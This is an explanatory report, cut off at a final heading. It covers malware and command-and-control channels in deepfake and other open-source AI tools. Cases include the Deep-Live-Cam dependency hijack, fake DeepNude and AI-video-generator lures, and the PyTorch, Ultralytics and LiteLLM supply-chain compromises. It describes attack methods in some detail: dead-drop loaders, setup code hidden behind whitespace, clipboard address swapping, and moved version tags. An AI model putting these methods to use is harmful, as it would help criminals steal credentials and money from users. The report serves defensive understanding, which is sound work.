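# Backdoors and command-and-control channels in deepfake software and other open-source AI tools

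## What is a command-and-control channel, and what is a deepfake program made of?

Deepfake software uses machine learning to put one person's face or voice onto another person's picture, recording or live video. Much of it is open source, meaning that the developers publish the source code and anyone may download, run and change it. Most of these programs are Python applications. They usually install outside packages, called dependencies, and load model files, which hold the numbers that a neural network learned in training. Nearly all of this comes from people the user has never heard of. An attacker who gets code into any one part can run it on the computer of anyone who installs that part. In September 2026, somebody did this to Deep-Live-Cam, a widely used face-swapping program.

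The amount of damage depends on what the code can do by itself and whether it keeps a connection open to whoever planted it.

### One cycle of command and control

A command-and-control (C2) channel is the connection through which an attacker sends instructions or new code to a compromised machine. The American non-profit MITRE keeps a catalogue of attack techniques that many security teams use as a common vocabulary. Its *Command and Control* entry lists 18 techniques, from ordinary web requests to USB sticks that people carry between machines.

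The compromised machine usually opens the connection, because home routers and office firewalls block most unsolicited incoming connections but let computers connect out to the web.

The Python package dydx-v4-client illustrates these steps. Programmers use it to write software that trades on dYdX, a cryptocurrency exchange. In January 2026, the security company Socket disclosed that one release contained malicious code. According to The Hacker News' *Compromised dYdX npm and PyPI Packages Deliver Wallet Stealers and RAT Malware* (2026), the code ran as soon as a program imported (loaded) the package. It retrieved commands from an outside server and executed them, and on Windows it did this without opening a console window.

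In a full cycle, the malware then sends back the result, waits, and checks for another command. Security staff call this repeated contact a beacon. MITRE notes that commands, and often their results, travel inside normal-looking traffic. A person watching the network may therefore see only a Python program fetching web pages. Some malware instead reads its instructions from a dead drop, which is a page on an ordinary public service, and either sends nothing back or sends its results somewhere else.

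### Four degrees of harm

Malicious code can do harm without a command-and-control channel. The simplest kind adds an unwanted function that does one fixed thing and receives no commands. SafeDep's *Deep-Live-Cam Supply Chain Attack* documents a payload of this kind (a payload is the code that does the attacker's actual work). It replaced cryptocurrency addresses in copied text with others written into the code, so a victim who pastes the wrong address sends the money there.

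One-way theft goes further. An infostealer collects passwords, session cookies, keys and wallets and sends them out without needing a reply. On July 11, 2026, an attacker published a malicious release of jscrambler, a JavaScript build tool, on npm, the public store (or package registry) for JavaScript packages. The Hacker News' *Compromised jscrambler 8.14.0 npm Release Drops Rust Infostealer During Install* (2026) describes how the installation alone started a program that searched the machine for secrets and sent them to the attacker's server. Deleting such a program does not undo the theft, and a stolen session cookie may let the thief into an account from another computer. Real malware often spans more than one of these degrees. The jscrambler malware also arranged to survive a restart on Windows and macOS, and its Linux version could load code into the kernel, the core of the operating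 system.

A loader is a small piece of code that fetches and starts other code. Interactive remote control, the most serious level, lets an attacker give commands and see the results. Its simplest form is a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's over which the attacker types commands. Versions with more features are called remote access trojans, or RATs.

A loader gives an attacker much of what remote control would. It runs whatever the server sends, so the attacker doesn't have to decide beforehand what the attack is for. If the loader first sends a description of the machine, the attacker can choose a payload to suit it, such as a remote-control program. Help Net Security's *Fake ChatGPT and Claude installers on GitHub are dropping Deno RAT malware* (2026) describes one such sequence. A first program called DinDoor sent system details to its controller and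 downloaded further payloads, including a RAT that could run any command, take screenshots, manage files, route the attacker's traffic through the victim's machine and stream the screen live.

A bare loader has no return path, so the attacker cannot see the effect of a command and pick the next one until a later program supplies one. If the loader checks in every hour instead of downloading only once, the attacker can choose a new payload every hour. Defenders who recover a payload from one machine therefore know only what the server sent to that machine at that time. Other victims may have received something else.

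### The parts of a face-swapping program

Deep-Live-Cam puts the face from a single photograph on whoever sits in front of the webcam, in real time and on the user's own computer. Kenneth Estanislao maintains it under the account name hacksider. It descends from an older program called roop, and about 96,600 GitHub users had starred it by September 2026. Biometric Update's *Free face swap tool goes to number one on GitHub*, written when the program first became famous in August 2024, repeats a fair description of it as several existing software packages under a new interface.

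| Part | Who made it | Where it comes from | When its code runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application code | Estanislao and other contributors | GitHub | When the user starts the program |
| Python dependencies | Many unrelated projects and companies | Mostly PyPI, the package registry for Python | Partly during installation, otherwise when the program imports them |
| Face-analysis and face-swap models | InsightFace | InsightFace's download server, or copies on model-sharing sites | A library loads the file, then computes with it for each frame |
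| Face-restoration model (GFPGAN) | Tencent's ARC Lab | GitHub, or a copy on a model-sharing site | When the user turns on the "face enhancer" |
| Video libraries (OpenCV, FFmpeg) | Two long-standing open-source projects | PyPI for OpenCV, a separate download for FFmpeg | While the program reads the camera or handles video files |
| Graphics drivers and toolkits | NVIDIA and other hardware makers | The manufacturer | The driver from the moment the computer starts, the toolkit when a model computes |

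The application code is the smallest of these. In a 2025 copy of the project, posted under the title *Upload folder using huggingface_hub*, the Python files total just under 3,000 lines, and about 1,200 of those draw the window and its buttons. One person could read all of it in an afternoon, but hardly anyone could read the rest of the program.

A text file called requirements.txt names the dependencies, and Python's installation tool, pip, fetches whatever it lists. Mzphyr's *dlcmuz / requirements.txt* reproduces the list in that copy, which has 17 packages. They include the machine-learning frameworks PyTorch and TensorFlow, OpenCV for camera images, a toolkit for the program's window, a nudity filter, and insightface, the library that finds and compares faces. Pip also installs the dependencies that many of these packages have, so the real total is well above 17. The list fixes an exact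 version for most packages but not for TensorFlow, and it directs pip to a second server, outside PyPI, for PyTorch.

Installing a ready-built package only copies files. When a package arrives as source, pip has to build it first, and the build can execute a Python script that the package's author wrote. SafeDep stresses that malicious code in such a script runs before the user has opened the program, and that a later installation error does not undo its effects. Deep-Live-Cam's dependencies include a legitimate package of this sort, InsightFace, whose version 0.7.3 is published on PyPI only as source.

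Building insightface can be troublesome on Windows, which may be why the maintainer, hacksider, also offers a compiled copy. The 874-kilobyte file sits next to the models in *deep-live-cam* on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing model files (a model hub). A user who installs it skips the build step but has to trust a binary from the maintainer's personal account, and a binary is harder to inspect than source code.

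The model that performs the face swap is inswapper, from InsightFace. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, a research paper of July 2025, classes it as closed-source, even though the file circulates freely. InsightFace's *Enterprise Face & Person AI* offers commercial licences for it. On the example page for the free version, which linked to Google Drive, InsightFace wrote that it no longer maintained the model. Users of Deep-Live-Cam can instead get it from hacksider, in versions of 554 and 277 megabytes, along with the 349-megabyte GFPGAN file that sharpens the swapped face. The GFPGAN file is in pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program loads it.

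The program may download these files automatically. In roop, the face-swapping module (a copy survives as *face swapper*) downloads the model during a preliminary check, and a second function loads it when the program first needs it. Similarly, according to InsightFace, creating the insightface library's main object downloads a default 326-megabyte set of face-analysis models. These downloads do not go through pip, so a security team that checks only requirements.txt will miss the model files.

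A software backdoor is hidden code that gives an outsider access to, or control of, the machine running the program. A model backdoor is a behavior that someone trained into a model's weights to appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger. It does not give anyone remote access.

The remaining parts come from outside Python. An installation guide, *How to use Deep Live Cam Real-Time Face Swap* (2024), sends readers to separate sites for Python, FFmpeg and, if they own an NVIDIA card, the CUDA toolkit, which lets programs compute on the card. All three are respectable software, but each is another download that a beginner might get from the wrong place.

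### Whose permissions the program has

On an ordinary desktop computer, a program has the permissions of the person who starts it. The operating system does not separate Estanislao's 3,000 lines from the libraries they call. Both run with the user's permissions, as do pip and every build script it executes. Graphics drivers are the exception, since part of a driver runs inside the kernel with far greater rights, and installing one normally requires an administrator's approval.

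Malware can steal most of what a thief wants with ordinary user permissions. The Hacker News reported that the jscrambler payload ran with "whatever access your install process had". It looked for passwords and cookies in browsers, keys for Amazon, Microsoft and Google cloud accounts, cryptocurrency wallets, the vault of the Bitwarden password manager, and logged-in sessions of Discord, Slack and Telegram. It also searched the settings files of AI coding tools such as Claude Desktop and Cursor, where people often leave access keys. Someone who tries face-swapping software on the computer they use for work gives the program access to many of these. They have also already given it permission to use the camera, which it needs to work.

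macOS is stricter than this in places. It keeps some folders closed until the user grants "Full Disk Access", and it guards stored passwords in a keychain. Malware gets around this by asking. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package Posing as OpenClaw Installer Deploys RAT, Steals macOS Credentials* (2026) describes a fake installer for OpenClaw, an AI agent, that showed a false keychain prompt to obtain the system password. If it could not read the browser's folder, it displayed instructions for granting full disk access, with a button that opened the right settings page.

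Python's virtual environments and pip's "build isolation" do not protect users from malicious code, although they sound like they do. Guides commonly tell users to install Deep-Live-Cam in a virtual environment. *How to use Deep Live Cam Real-Time Face Swap* correctly explains that this keeps the packages of different projects from conflicting, but code inside the environment can still read the user's documents. Build isolation separates one set of build tools from another when pip builds a package, and SafeDep points out that it is not a security sandbox.

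### Supply-chain attacks and plain trickery

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker alters something that the victim rightly regards as genuine: the program, one of its dependencies, or the account or build process that releases them. In the dYdX case, the package had the right name and was in the right registry, and whoever uploaded the bad release used legitimate publishing credentials, so a developer who installed it had made no mistake.

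The attackers who spread DinDoor used fake ChatGPT and Claude installers rather than tampering with the real products. Help Net Security reported that they put counterfeit projects on GitHub and SourceForge, advertised them through hijacked YouTube channels whose videos drew more than 50,000 views, and told visitors to paste a command into a terminal. Visitors could have avoided the attack by going to the real maker's website, but that would not have helped the dYdX developer.

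The false OpenClaw installer was an imitation with its own name and uploader, and no user of the real OpenClaw received it through an update. By that test it was trickery rather than a supply-chain attack, though the case is awkward because it too was on npm, and some writers count any malicious package in a registry as a supply-chain attack. The Hacker News put its downloads at 178, while jscrambler, a genuine package that people already used, had about 15,800 a week.

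## Has deepfake software carried malware?

Yes. In September 2026 the official repository of Deep-Live-Cam directed new users to malicious code for almost ten hours. Eight years earlier, the developer of FakeApp, one of the first face-swapping programs for non-programmers, built a cryptocurrency miner into a release. In both cases users got the unwanted code from the genuine program.

Most other malware connected with deepfakes came from criminals who used the name of a deepfake program, or promised the same features, and delivered malware instead. When Deep-Live-Cam first became famous, Dataconomy (2024) warned that copies from anywhere other than the official GitHub repository might contain malware. That was reasonable advice at the time, but on September 8, 2026, the people at risk were those who followed it and downloaded from the official repository.

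### The attack on Deep-Live-Cam

The attacker began preparing at least three days ahead. SafeDep found from GitHub's public records that someone opened an account on September 5 and created a repository in it called "requests". Requests is also the name of one of the most downloaded Python libraries, which programs use to fetch things from the web. The fake version used the same package name and kept the links to the real project. A page on Telegraph, a free service for publishing text, has the same date and held the next part of the attack.

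| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| September 5 | Someone creates the GitHub account and the false Requests repository, and publishes the Telegraph page |
| September 8, 15:58:54 | The malicious change reaches Deep-Live-Cam's main branch under hacksider's name |
| September 9, 01:26:18 | A user called fred-cardoso opens issue #1930 and identifies the malicious dependency |
| September 9, 01:37:35 | A second change, which undoes the first, reaches the main branch |
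| September 9, 01:39:12 | hacksider reports having changed the password and keys, and closes the issue |

The malicious change, or commit, was titled "chore: update requirements.txt", a typical label for routine upkeep. It rewrote 18 entries in the list of dependencies so that pip would fetch those packages from source repositories. It also added one new entry, which sent pip to the fake Requests. An entry pointing to a stranger's repository would have stood out in the old list, but this one looked much like the rewritten entries around it. SafeDep considers concealment a plausible reason for the bulk rewrite, but notes that the commit alone cannot prove what the attacker intended.

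From that moment, anyone who downloaded the program from the main branch and followed the usual installation steps also installed the false package. Because the package came as source code, pip ran its setup script. The second line of that script began with an ordinary instruction, followed by 434 spaces and then the malicious code. In most editors and review tools, the spaces push the malicious code past the right edge of the window. The attacker gave the variables names in Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters, which makes the code tiring to read even for someone who scrolls over to it.

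After the hidden code had run, the script checked the Python version and stopped with an error if it was older than 3.10. A user with an older version would have seen a believable message about upgrading Python and might have concluded that nothing had been installed.

The hidden code unpacked itself in two steps into a loader, which worked as follows:

1. It checked the operating system and stopped unless it was on Windows or macOS.
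2. It looked for a script that an earlier run might have saved. If it found one, it started that script and downloaded nothing.
3. Otherwise it read the Telegraph page, removed the web formatting and saved the remaining text as a Python script.
4. It sent a request to a public service, apparently a visitor counter.
5. It started the saved script without a visible window.

The Telegraph page was a dead drop, so the attacker didn't have to run a server that investigators could trace or shut down. The page was still delivering the malicious code when SafeDep published its analysis.

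The saved script set itself to start at every login and then read the clipboard about three times a second. When the copied text changed, the script looked for strings of 26 to 120 letters and digits and tested whether each was a valid Bitcoin, Ethereum, Tron or Solana address. Several of these formats include a checksum, a few characters calculated from the rest to catch typing errors. By verifying the checksum, the malware avoided altering text that only resembled an address, a change the user might have noticed.

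If the string passed, the script replaced it with one of the attacker's addresses for the same currency. For Bitcoin, which has several address formats, it usually chose one in the same format. The substitution also worked inside longer text, so someone who copied a message with payment instructions would paste it with only the address changed, and would then approve the payment themselves. The trick is old. Antipov (2026), in *Доверие к открытому коду обернулось взломом*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, notes that it had become common enough for the browser maker Opera to add a protection against it that summer.

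fred-cardoso raised the alarm after nine hours and 27 minutes, and the correction was in place 11 minutes later. The maintainer also reported unusual access to the account despite two-factor authentication, so SafeDep regards the incident as an account compromise. The evidence does not identify the stolen credential. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists both commits separately, with times within 20 seconds of SafeDep's.

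### How many people did it reach?

Nobody has published an estimate of how many computers the code infected or how much money anyone lost. SafeDep says its evidence establishes what the code does, but not these figures. Two later articles, Antipov's of September 12 and Fadda's (2026) *Deep-Live-Cam infetto* of September 14, repeat SafeDep's findings without adding an estimate. Fadda considers this uncertainty a bigger problem than the technique for anyone who has to assess the damage.

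The project's roughly 96,000 GitHub stars, cited in headlines, are a poor guide to the number of victims. People who had installed Deep-Live-Cam before September 8 and left their copy unchanged did not receive the false package. On Linux, the loader stopped before downloading anything. The potential victims are therefore Windows and macOS users who installed the program, or reinstalled its dependencies, using the altered list.

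The project's growth gives a rough idea of scale. According to Ecosyste.ms, it had 98,186 stars by November 17, about 1,600 more than ten weeks earlier. That is about 23 a day, or nine in the time that the malicious commit was on the main branch. Many people install a program without starring it, and some star it without installing it, so nine is not an estimate of the number of victims. But the number of installations that day was probably much closer to the number of new users in a day than to 96,000.

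The danger lasted longer than nine hours and 39 minutes. Someone who downloaded the project on the evening of September 8 and installed it a week later would still have used the altered list. So would anyone who installed from a fork (a personal copy on GitHub) that its owner had created or updated during those hours. The project had 14,329 forks in November, but nobody has reported how many contained the malicious entry. Undoing the commit also did not stop the script on machines where it was already running.

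The visitor counter may have given the attacker a tally, but an unreliable one. The loader contacted the counter before starting the saved script, so, as SafeDep points out, a visit would not prove that the script ran.

Losses might be easier to investigate. SafeDep published the attacker's addresses, and transactions on Bitcoin, Ethereum, Tron and Solana are public, so anyone can look up what those addresses received. But a payment would not show that the sender had used Deep-Live-Cam, because the attacker could have used the same addresses in other malware. Little evidence identifies the attacker. The script contains an error message in Russian, which SafeDep treats as a minor clue to the author's language.

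The project carried on. Ecosyste.ms recorded new work on it in November, and the dependencies it listed then did not include the false Requests.

### FakeApp's cryptocurrency miner

FakeApp, a program that let people make face-swapped videos without writing code, included a cryptocurrency miner in version 2.2, released in February 2018. Such a miner uses a computer's processor or graphics card, and its owner's electricity, to earn cryptocurrency for somebody else. FakeApp's developer added the miner, whereas in the Deep-Live-Cam case an outsider abused the maintainer's account.

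Face-swapping software is a good place to hide a cryptocurrency miner because it already puts the graphics card under heavy load. FakeApp, for example, had to train a model on pictures of a face before it could swap it. Malwarebytes' *Deepfakes FakeApp tool (briefly) includes cryptominer* (2018) quotes a Reddit user who wrote that the miner ran only during training so that people would not notice it. The miner used Coinhive, a service better known for mining in website visitors' browsers. Two weeks earlier, Malwarebytes' *New Deepfakes forum goes mining with Coinhive* (2018) had reported the same service on a forum for deepfake videos.

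Whether the developer hid the miner is disputed. The developer called it a voluntary donation feature, worth about $10 a week, and had included a notice in the program's changelog that users could not skip. The notice was missing from the website, which the developer admitted forgetting to update. Users could turn the miner off, but they had to do so again every time they restarted the program. The developer described this as an old bug that affected every setting, which may be true.

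The reaction was hostile, and the developer withdrew the release after a day and uploaded one without the miner. Meanwhile, users learned to tell the two apart by file size. The version with the miner was 70.68 megabytes, 100 kilobytes larger than the other. One forum offered both downloads, each labeled.

Whether the miner was malware is debatable. The developer disclosed it, though badly, and nobody reported theft or remote access. But it used other people's hardware for the developer's profit, in some cases without their informed agreement, which is enough to count it as an unwanted function.

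### Fake DeepNude downloads

DeepNude was a program that made fake nude pictures from photographs of clothed women. Its developer withdrew it on June 27, 2019. According to PCrisk's *How to remove Qulab stealer from the system*, the website, the download links and the project's GitHub pages disappeared. Many people still wanted the program but could no longer get it from an official source.

Criminals posted YouTube videos about DeepNude with a link in the description. The link led to a page on Pastebin, a text-sharing site, and from there to a file on the file-sharing service Mega or MediaFire. G5 Cyber Security's *Fake DeepNude Downloads Gives You Malware Instead of Nudes* reports that the videos promised a cracked premium version for Windows, Android and iOS, and that a security researcher known as Frost identified the download as an infostealer called Qulab.

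Qulab collected saved passwords and cookies from browsers, chat logs from Discord, and login details for the game platform Steam and for file-transfer programs. It took text files and cryptocurrency wallets from the desktop. It also replaced cryptocurrency addresses on the clipboard, as the Deep-Live-Cam attacker did seven years later. Its developers sold it on hacker forums for about $30, so the people behind the videos needed little skill or money.

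PCrisk's owner sells malware-removal software, which is a reason for caution about its description of the danger as "severe". But a recording by ANY.RUN (2019), a service that runs suspicious files on an isolated computer and logs what they do, supports PCrisk's main points. The service analysed a file called "DeepNude v.3.exe" on July 9, 2019. The program copied itself to a folder with a name resembling a Windows component, read Chrome and Firefox cookies, looked up the computer's public internet address and connected to the messaging service Telegram. A detection rule matched its traffic to Qulab or Masad, a related infostealer. The file's header gives the same day as the build date. That date is easy to falsify, but if it is correct, somebody was still producing new versions twelve days after the real program was withdrawn.

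PCrisk says that Qulab sent what it stole through Telegram and had no command-and-control server of its own. A Telegram account could in principle also have carried commands back to the malware, but neither source describes any, so the documented harm is theft.

Similar schemes have used programs that are not quite deepfake software. In July 2019, while the DeepNude videos were circulating, people who downloaded the face-editing app FaceApp from unofficial sources received MobiDash, which installs unwanted advertising software. Bonderud (2019) reports that the security company Kaspersky counted at least 500 infections in 48 hours, one of the few such counts in this field.

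In November 2022, criminals exploited a TikTok filter that made people's bodies seem invisible. They offered software that would supposedly remove the filter from videos of people who had undressed to use it. They also supplied a video on how to install packages from GitHub. The security company Sophos observed that no developer would need such instructions, and took this as a sign that the attackers were targeting anyone who would install the code. Deepfake programs attract similar users, many of whom follow installation steps they do not fully understand.

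The Belgian police warn that "deep nude" apps very often contain malware or spyware, but they give no figures. The individual cases are not enough to establish how common the problem is among such apps.

### FIN7's "deepnude" websites

By 2024 FIN7, a much more capable group, was using the same lure. FIN7 is a criminal organisation with ties to Russia that has attacked retailers, banks, media companies and others since at least 2013. Silent Push's *FIN7 hosting honeypot domains with malicious AI Generators* describes at least seven websites on which the group offered a generator of fake nudes. The security company helped get the sites taken down, and all were offline when it published its findings. Vumetric's *FIN7 hackers launch deepfake nude "generator" sites to spread malware* covered the story in the trade press on October 2, 2024.

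The group built two kinds of site. One had a "free download" button that sent the visitor to another domain, and from there to a file on Dropbox or a similar service. The other had a "free trial" button that prompted the visitor to upload a photograph. After the upload, the visitor saw a message that the trial was ready to download, with a request to agree to use "scientific materials" for personal purposes only. That wording seems to be left over from another scam. The visitor then received an archive containing Lumma, an infostealer. The upload step probably made the site more convincing, because people would expect to upload a picture to a real one.

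Silent Push also analyzed an installer called DeepNude Generator, which some of the sites offered directly. The installer first obtained the address of the attackers' server, which they had stored in the username of a Steam profile, and then downloaded an archive containing D3F@ck Loader. Silent Push found that the campaign had also used Redline, another infostealer. The same operation also used fake copies of Zoom, the remote-login program PuTTY and a Fortnite cheat as bait.

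Silent Push documents a loader and several infostealers on the deepfake sites, but does not report finding NetSupport there, a program that gives an attacker control of a machine. FIN7 was distributing NetSupport at about the same time through other websites, where it posed as business services and told visitors they needed a browser extension.

Infostealers alone worried Silent Push because employees might run them on work computers. The malware could then steal company passwords, which criminals can use to break into the company's systems and deploy ransomware.

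### UNC6032's fake video generators

The most serious harm on record came from websites that imitated commercial AI video generators such as Luma AI, Kling AI and Canva Dream Lab, which make videos from text or still images. *Text-to-Malware* (Ion, Joven and Gupta, 2025) describes an investigation of these sites by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. Mandiant calls the group behind them UNC6032 and believes it has a connection to Vietnam. The generators are not strictly face-swapping programs, but they attract people with similar interests.

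The group advertised mostly on Facebook and a little on LinkedIn. Since mid-2024 it had run thousands of advertisements for more than 30 websites, using its own Facebook pages and hijacked ones. Most advertisements ran only briefly. The group kept registering new domains and often advertised them within days. Meta had removed many of the advertisements and accounts before Mandiant contacted it.

The investigators examined a sample of more than 120 advertisements. According to Facebook's records, these had a combined reach of over 2.3 million users in the European Union. Reach is an estimate of how many accounts saw an advertisement at least once, and does not measure how many people clicked, downloaded the file or opened it. The figure also excludes users outside the European Union and advertisements outside the sample, so it provides neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of victims.

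In the case Ion and colleagues followed in detail, a victim clicked on a Facebook advertisement for a "Luma Dream AI Machine". The site let visitors enter a description of a video, showed a loading bar for a few seconds, then offered a download. Every visitor got an archive that was already on the server, whatever description they entered.

The file inside appeared to be a video. Its name contained ".mp4", then at least thirteen blank characters that pushed the real ending, ".exe", out of sight. That ending marks a Windows program, but the attackers had given the file the standard icon for videos. When the victim opened it, an error message suggested that the file was damaged. The attackers used this message to get the victim to try again, because the first run only unpacked the malware and the second run started it.

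Three more programs followed. GRIMPULL downloaded additional code. FROSTRIFT collected system information, checked for 48 browser extensions used for passwords, login codes and cryptocurrency, and could load new modules from the attackers. XWORM is a remote access trojan. The version on this machine could run shell commands, record keystrokes, take screenshots, download and start programs, and shut the computer down. It also reported to the attackers whether the machine had a webcam.

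Ion and colleagues suggest that the attackers used the overlapping programs so that the attack could continue if security software blocked one of them. Mandiant saw the same group steal passwords, cookies, credit-card data and Facebook information in other compromises.

### Cloned repositories in 2026

In 2026, criminals began to copy the repositories of AI tools. Help Net Security's *AI developers targeted via trojanized GitHub repositories* (2026) describes a campaign that the security company Netskope discovered. Its baits included ComfyUI, a widely used open-source program for generating images and video. The attackers cloned a well-known repository and either added malware in a harmless-looking subfolder or changed the download links in the installation instructions. The copy's front page looked authentic and still named the original contributor.

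Victims downloaded an archive containing SmartLoader, which sent the attackers a screenshot and a description of the machine, then received a list of tasks. In the case Netskope analysed, the task was to download more code, the last stage of which was an infostealer. The real ComfyUI project was not at fault. Users could have avoided the malware by checking which account owned the repository, but only if they already knew the right one.

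The DinDoor campaign of May 2026 gave the attackers full remote control. Help Net Security names ChatGPT, Claude and music-making tools such as AutoTune as the baits, but no deepfake programs.

### Has a genuine deepfake program given an attacker remote control?

The table sorts the cases by whether the victim had the genuine program and by the most serious harm the sources document. The levels of harm, from least to most serious, are an unwanted function, one-way theft, a loader, and interactive remote control.

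| Case | Genuine program or impostor? | Most serious harm documented | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeApp 2.2, February 2018 | Genuine; its own developer added the miner | Unwanted function | Malwarebytes |
| False DeepNude downloads, 2019 | Impostor | One-way theft | PCrisk, ANY.RUN |
| False FaceApp installers, July 2019 (face editing) | Impostor | Unwanted function (advertising) | Bonderud |
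| FIN7's "deepnude" sites, 2024 | Impostor | Loader, with infostealers | Silent Push |
| UNC6032's video-generator sites, from mid-2024 | Impostor | Interactive remote control | Ion and colleagues |
| Cloned AI repositories, including ComfyUI, 2026 | Impostor | Loader, then an infostealer | Help Net Security |
| Deep-Live-Cam, September 2026 | Genuine; an attacker altered its dependencies | Loader, then an unwanted function | SafeDep |

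No genuine deepfake program in this record is known to have given an attacker interactive remote control. Deep-Live-Cam came closest. Its loader would have run any Python code on the Telegraph page, including a remote access trojan, and whoever created the page could edit it after publication. The attacker could also have changed the fake Requests package at any time, because the dependency list did not pin a version and pip would have fetched whatever the repository then contained.

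The code that SafeDep recovered used little of this power. The final script did one thing, with a fixed set of addresses. At each login, the computer ran the copy saved on its disk without returning to the Telegraph page, and even a second installation would have reused that copy. SafeDep's list of network traces includes no server that the script would contact afterwards. As far as the recovered code shows, the attacker could choose what a machine received at installation but could not send it anything later.

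That conclusion holds only for the version of the page that SafeDep captured. Anyone who installed the program during those hours may have other malware on their machine besides the clipboard hijacker.

Security flaws should be counted separately from malware. Vulners' *DeepFaceLab Code Issues Vulnerabilities* lists a flaw in how DeepFaceLab, another well-known face-swapping program, turns saved data back into working objects. An attacker may be able to exploit such a flaw, but the entry does not report that anyone has, so it is not grounds for listing DeepFaceLab among programs that carried malware.

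All of these cases involve pictures or video. They do not show whether voice-cloning tools, or the closed-source face-swapping programs that criminals buy for fraud, have carried malware. Criminal buyers whose computers were infected would have reason to keep quiet, and researchers cannot read those programs' source code the way fred-cardoso could read Deep-Live-Cam's list of dependencies.

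## How does malicious code get into genuine AI packages?

The Deep-Live-Cam attacker took over a maintainer's account and edited the program's public list of dependencies. Between 2022 and 2026, other attackers reached users of AI tools without changing the tools' source code. They registered a package name that a project had left unregistered, abused an automated build, used a stolen credential to publish false releases, and offered a malicious extension for a genuine program.

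### A name that PyTorch had not registered

PyTorch, which Deep-Live-Cam and many other AI programs depend on, publishes stable releases and "nightly" builds, test versions of its newest code. In December 2022, the nightly builds for Linux depended on a package called torchtriton. The PyTorch project kept this package on its own download server and had not registered the name on PyPI.

Anyone can register an unused name on PyPI. Somebody registered torchtriton, the name of a package that PyTorch hosted on its own server, and uploaded a different package under it. Pip gave PyPI precedence over PyTorch's server, so people who followed the normal installation instructions received the PyPI package. This is called dependency confusion.

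PyTorch learned of the package on December 30 and warned everyone who had used pip to install a nightly build on Linux since December 25. A program in the false package read the computer's name, the username, and the environment variables, which are settings that often include access keys. It also read the user's SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the home folder, skipping large ones. It sent all of this out as encrypted DNS queries, the kind of lookup a computer normally makes to find a website's address.

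Fewer people probably lost data than installed the package, because the program ran only when other code imported triton, which PyTorch did not do by default. The stable releases never used the false package. According to the cloud-security company Wiz (2022), the package's creator denied any malicious intent and said they had deleted the data. Testers sometimes upload such packages. OSV's *MAL-2024-12247* (2024), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malware, describes a package named after ComfyUI that sent out basic details of the computer and was probably a security test. But the false triton package took private keys and a thousand personal files, which a demonstration would not require.

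PyTorch replaced the dependency with one called pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package under that name on PyPI so that no one else could claim it. Deep-Live-Cam's dependency list also points pip to a second server for PyTorch. The PyTorch project owns the name "torch" on PyPI, so an outsider could not repeat the attack with that package, but could do so with a package that existed only on the second server.

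### A flaw in Ultralytics' automated build

Ultralytics is a library that recognizes objects in images. Like many projects, it uses GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's scripts on GitHub's computers when, for example, someone proposes a change or prepares a release. This saves work, but it also lets strangers trigger the scripts.

The danger comes from scripts that insert a stranger's text into a command. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the titles of proposed changes as an example. If a script does not treat the title as plain text, someone can write a title that the computer executes. The security writer Bruce Schneier writes in *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* that Ultralytics' scripts had this type of flaw, and that somebody had reported it before the attack.

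The attacker used it to tamper with the build cache, a store of files that the build process reuses to save time. As a result, on December 4, 2024, the project's own build process produced a malicious version, 8.3.41, which downloaded a cryptocurrency miner called XMRig. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that this version stayed on PyPI for about 12 hours. A second malicious version, 8.3.42, came out three and a half hours after the first was removed and was available for an hour.

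On December 7 the attacker uploaded two more versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, directly to PyPI, bypassing the build process. Ultralytics had adopted Trusted Publishing, a system in which PyPI gives the build process a short-lived publishing token for each release. But an older, permanent token still worked, and the attacker used it. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) suggests that the token was left over from before the switch.

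Gooding (2024) reports in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* that two users reported problems with the first version. One noticed that the code on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub, and the other complained of a processor running at 100 percent.

The miner also reached people who generate images with ComfyUI. Although ComfyUI does not require Ultralytics, some of its most popular extensions do. ComfyUI's developers found that the miner ran only on macOS and Linux, which suggested to them that the attacker was targeting servers rather than home computers. Updating an existing extension usually did not change its dependencies, so they thought the likely victims were people who had installed a new extension while the malicious versions of Ultralytics were available.

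### How attackers got LiteLLM's publishing token

LiteLLM lets a program send requests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and dozens of other providers in one format. PyPI records about 15 to 20 million LiteLLM installations a week, many by automated systems. The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM began in a different program, a security scanner.

The scanner, Trivy, checks software for known flaws, and many projects run it automatically as part of their builds. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, describes how attackers exploited a badly configured build script in late February and took a powerful access token. Aqua Security disclosed this on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but not thoroughly enough. The replacement took a few days, according to the official vulnerability record reproduced in Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634*. An attacker who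 still held a valid token could have used it to read the new credentials as they appeared.

On March 19, at about 17:43 UTC, the attackers moved 76 of the 77 version tags in the repository that other projects use to run Trivy on GitHub. A tag labels a particular state of the code. Most people treat it as permanent, but anyone with sufficient access can point it at different code. Projects that requested a version several years old received new, malicious code under the old number. The attackers had copied the author, date and message of each original commit. The script ran the malware and then the real scan, so the results looked normal.

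The attackers also published a malicious release of the scanner itself, version 0.69.4. Aqua Security contained the attack about three hours after it began. The malware contained a comment naming it "TeamPCP Cloud stealer". TeamPCP is a criminal group known for attacking badly configured cloud systems. Aqua Security acknowledges that the label could have been planted to mislead investigators, but considers TeamPCP's involvement plausible because the malware resembles the group's earlier tools.

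LiteLLM's build process ran Trivy, a security scanner. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, identify three weaknesses in that process. The build did not specify a fixed version of Trivy, all its steps shared one environment, and the credentials for publishing releases were permanent and readable by every step. Trivy therefore had access to publishing credentials that a scanner does not need.

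The date of the token theft is uncertain. LiteLLM's last clean version before the attack, 1.82.6, was built using Trivy and released on March 22 at 06:35 UTC, according to Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*. Aqua Security says the malicious Trivy version, 0.69.4, was available only on the evening of March 19, and that the attackers did not release further malicious copies until the afternoon of March 22. Unless LiteLLM's system had kept a copy of 0.69.4, the token probably leaked during a different run.

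### What the two LiteLLM releases did

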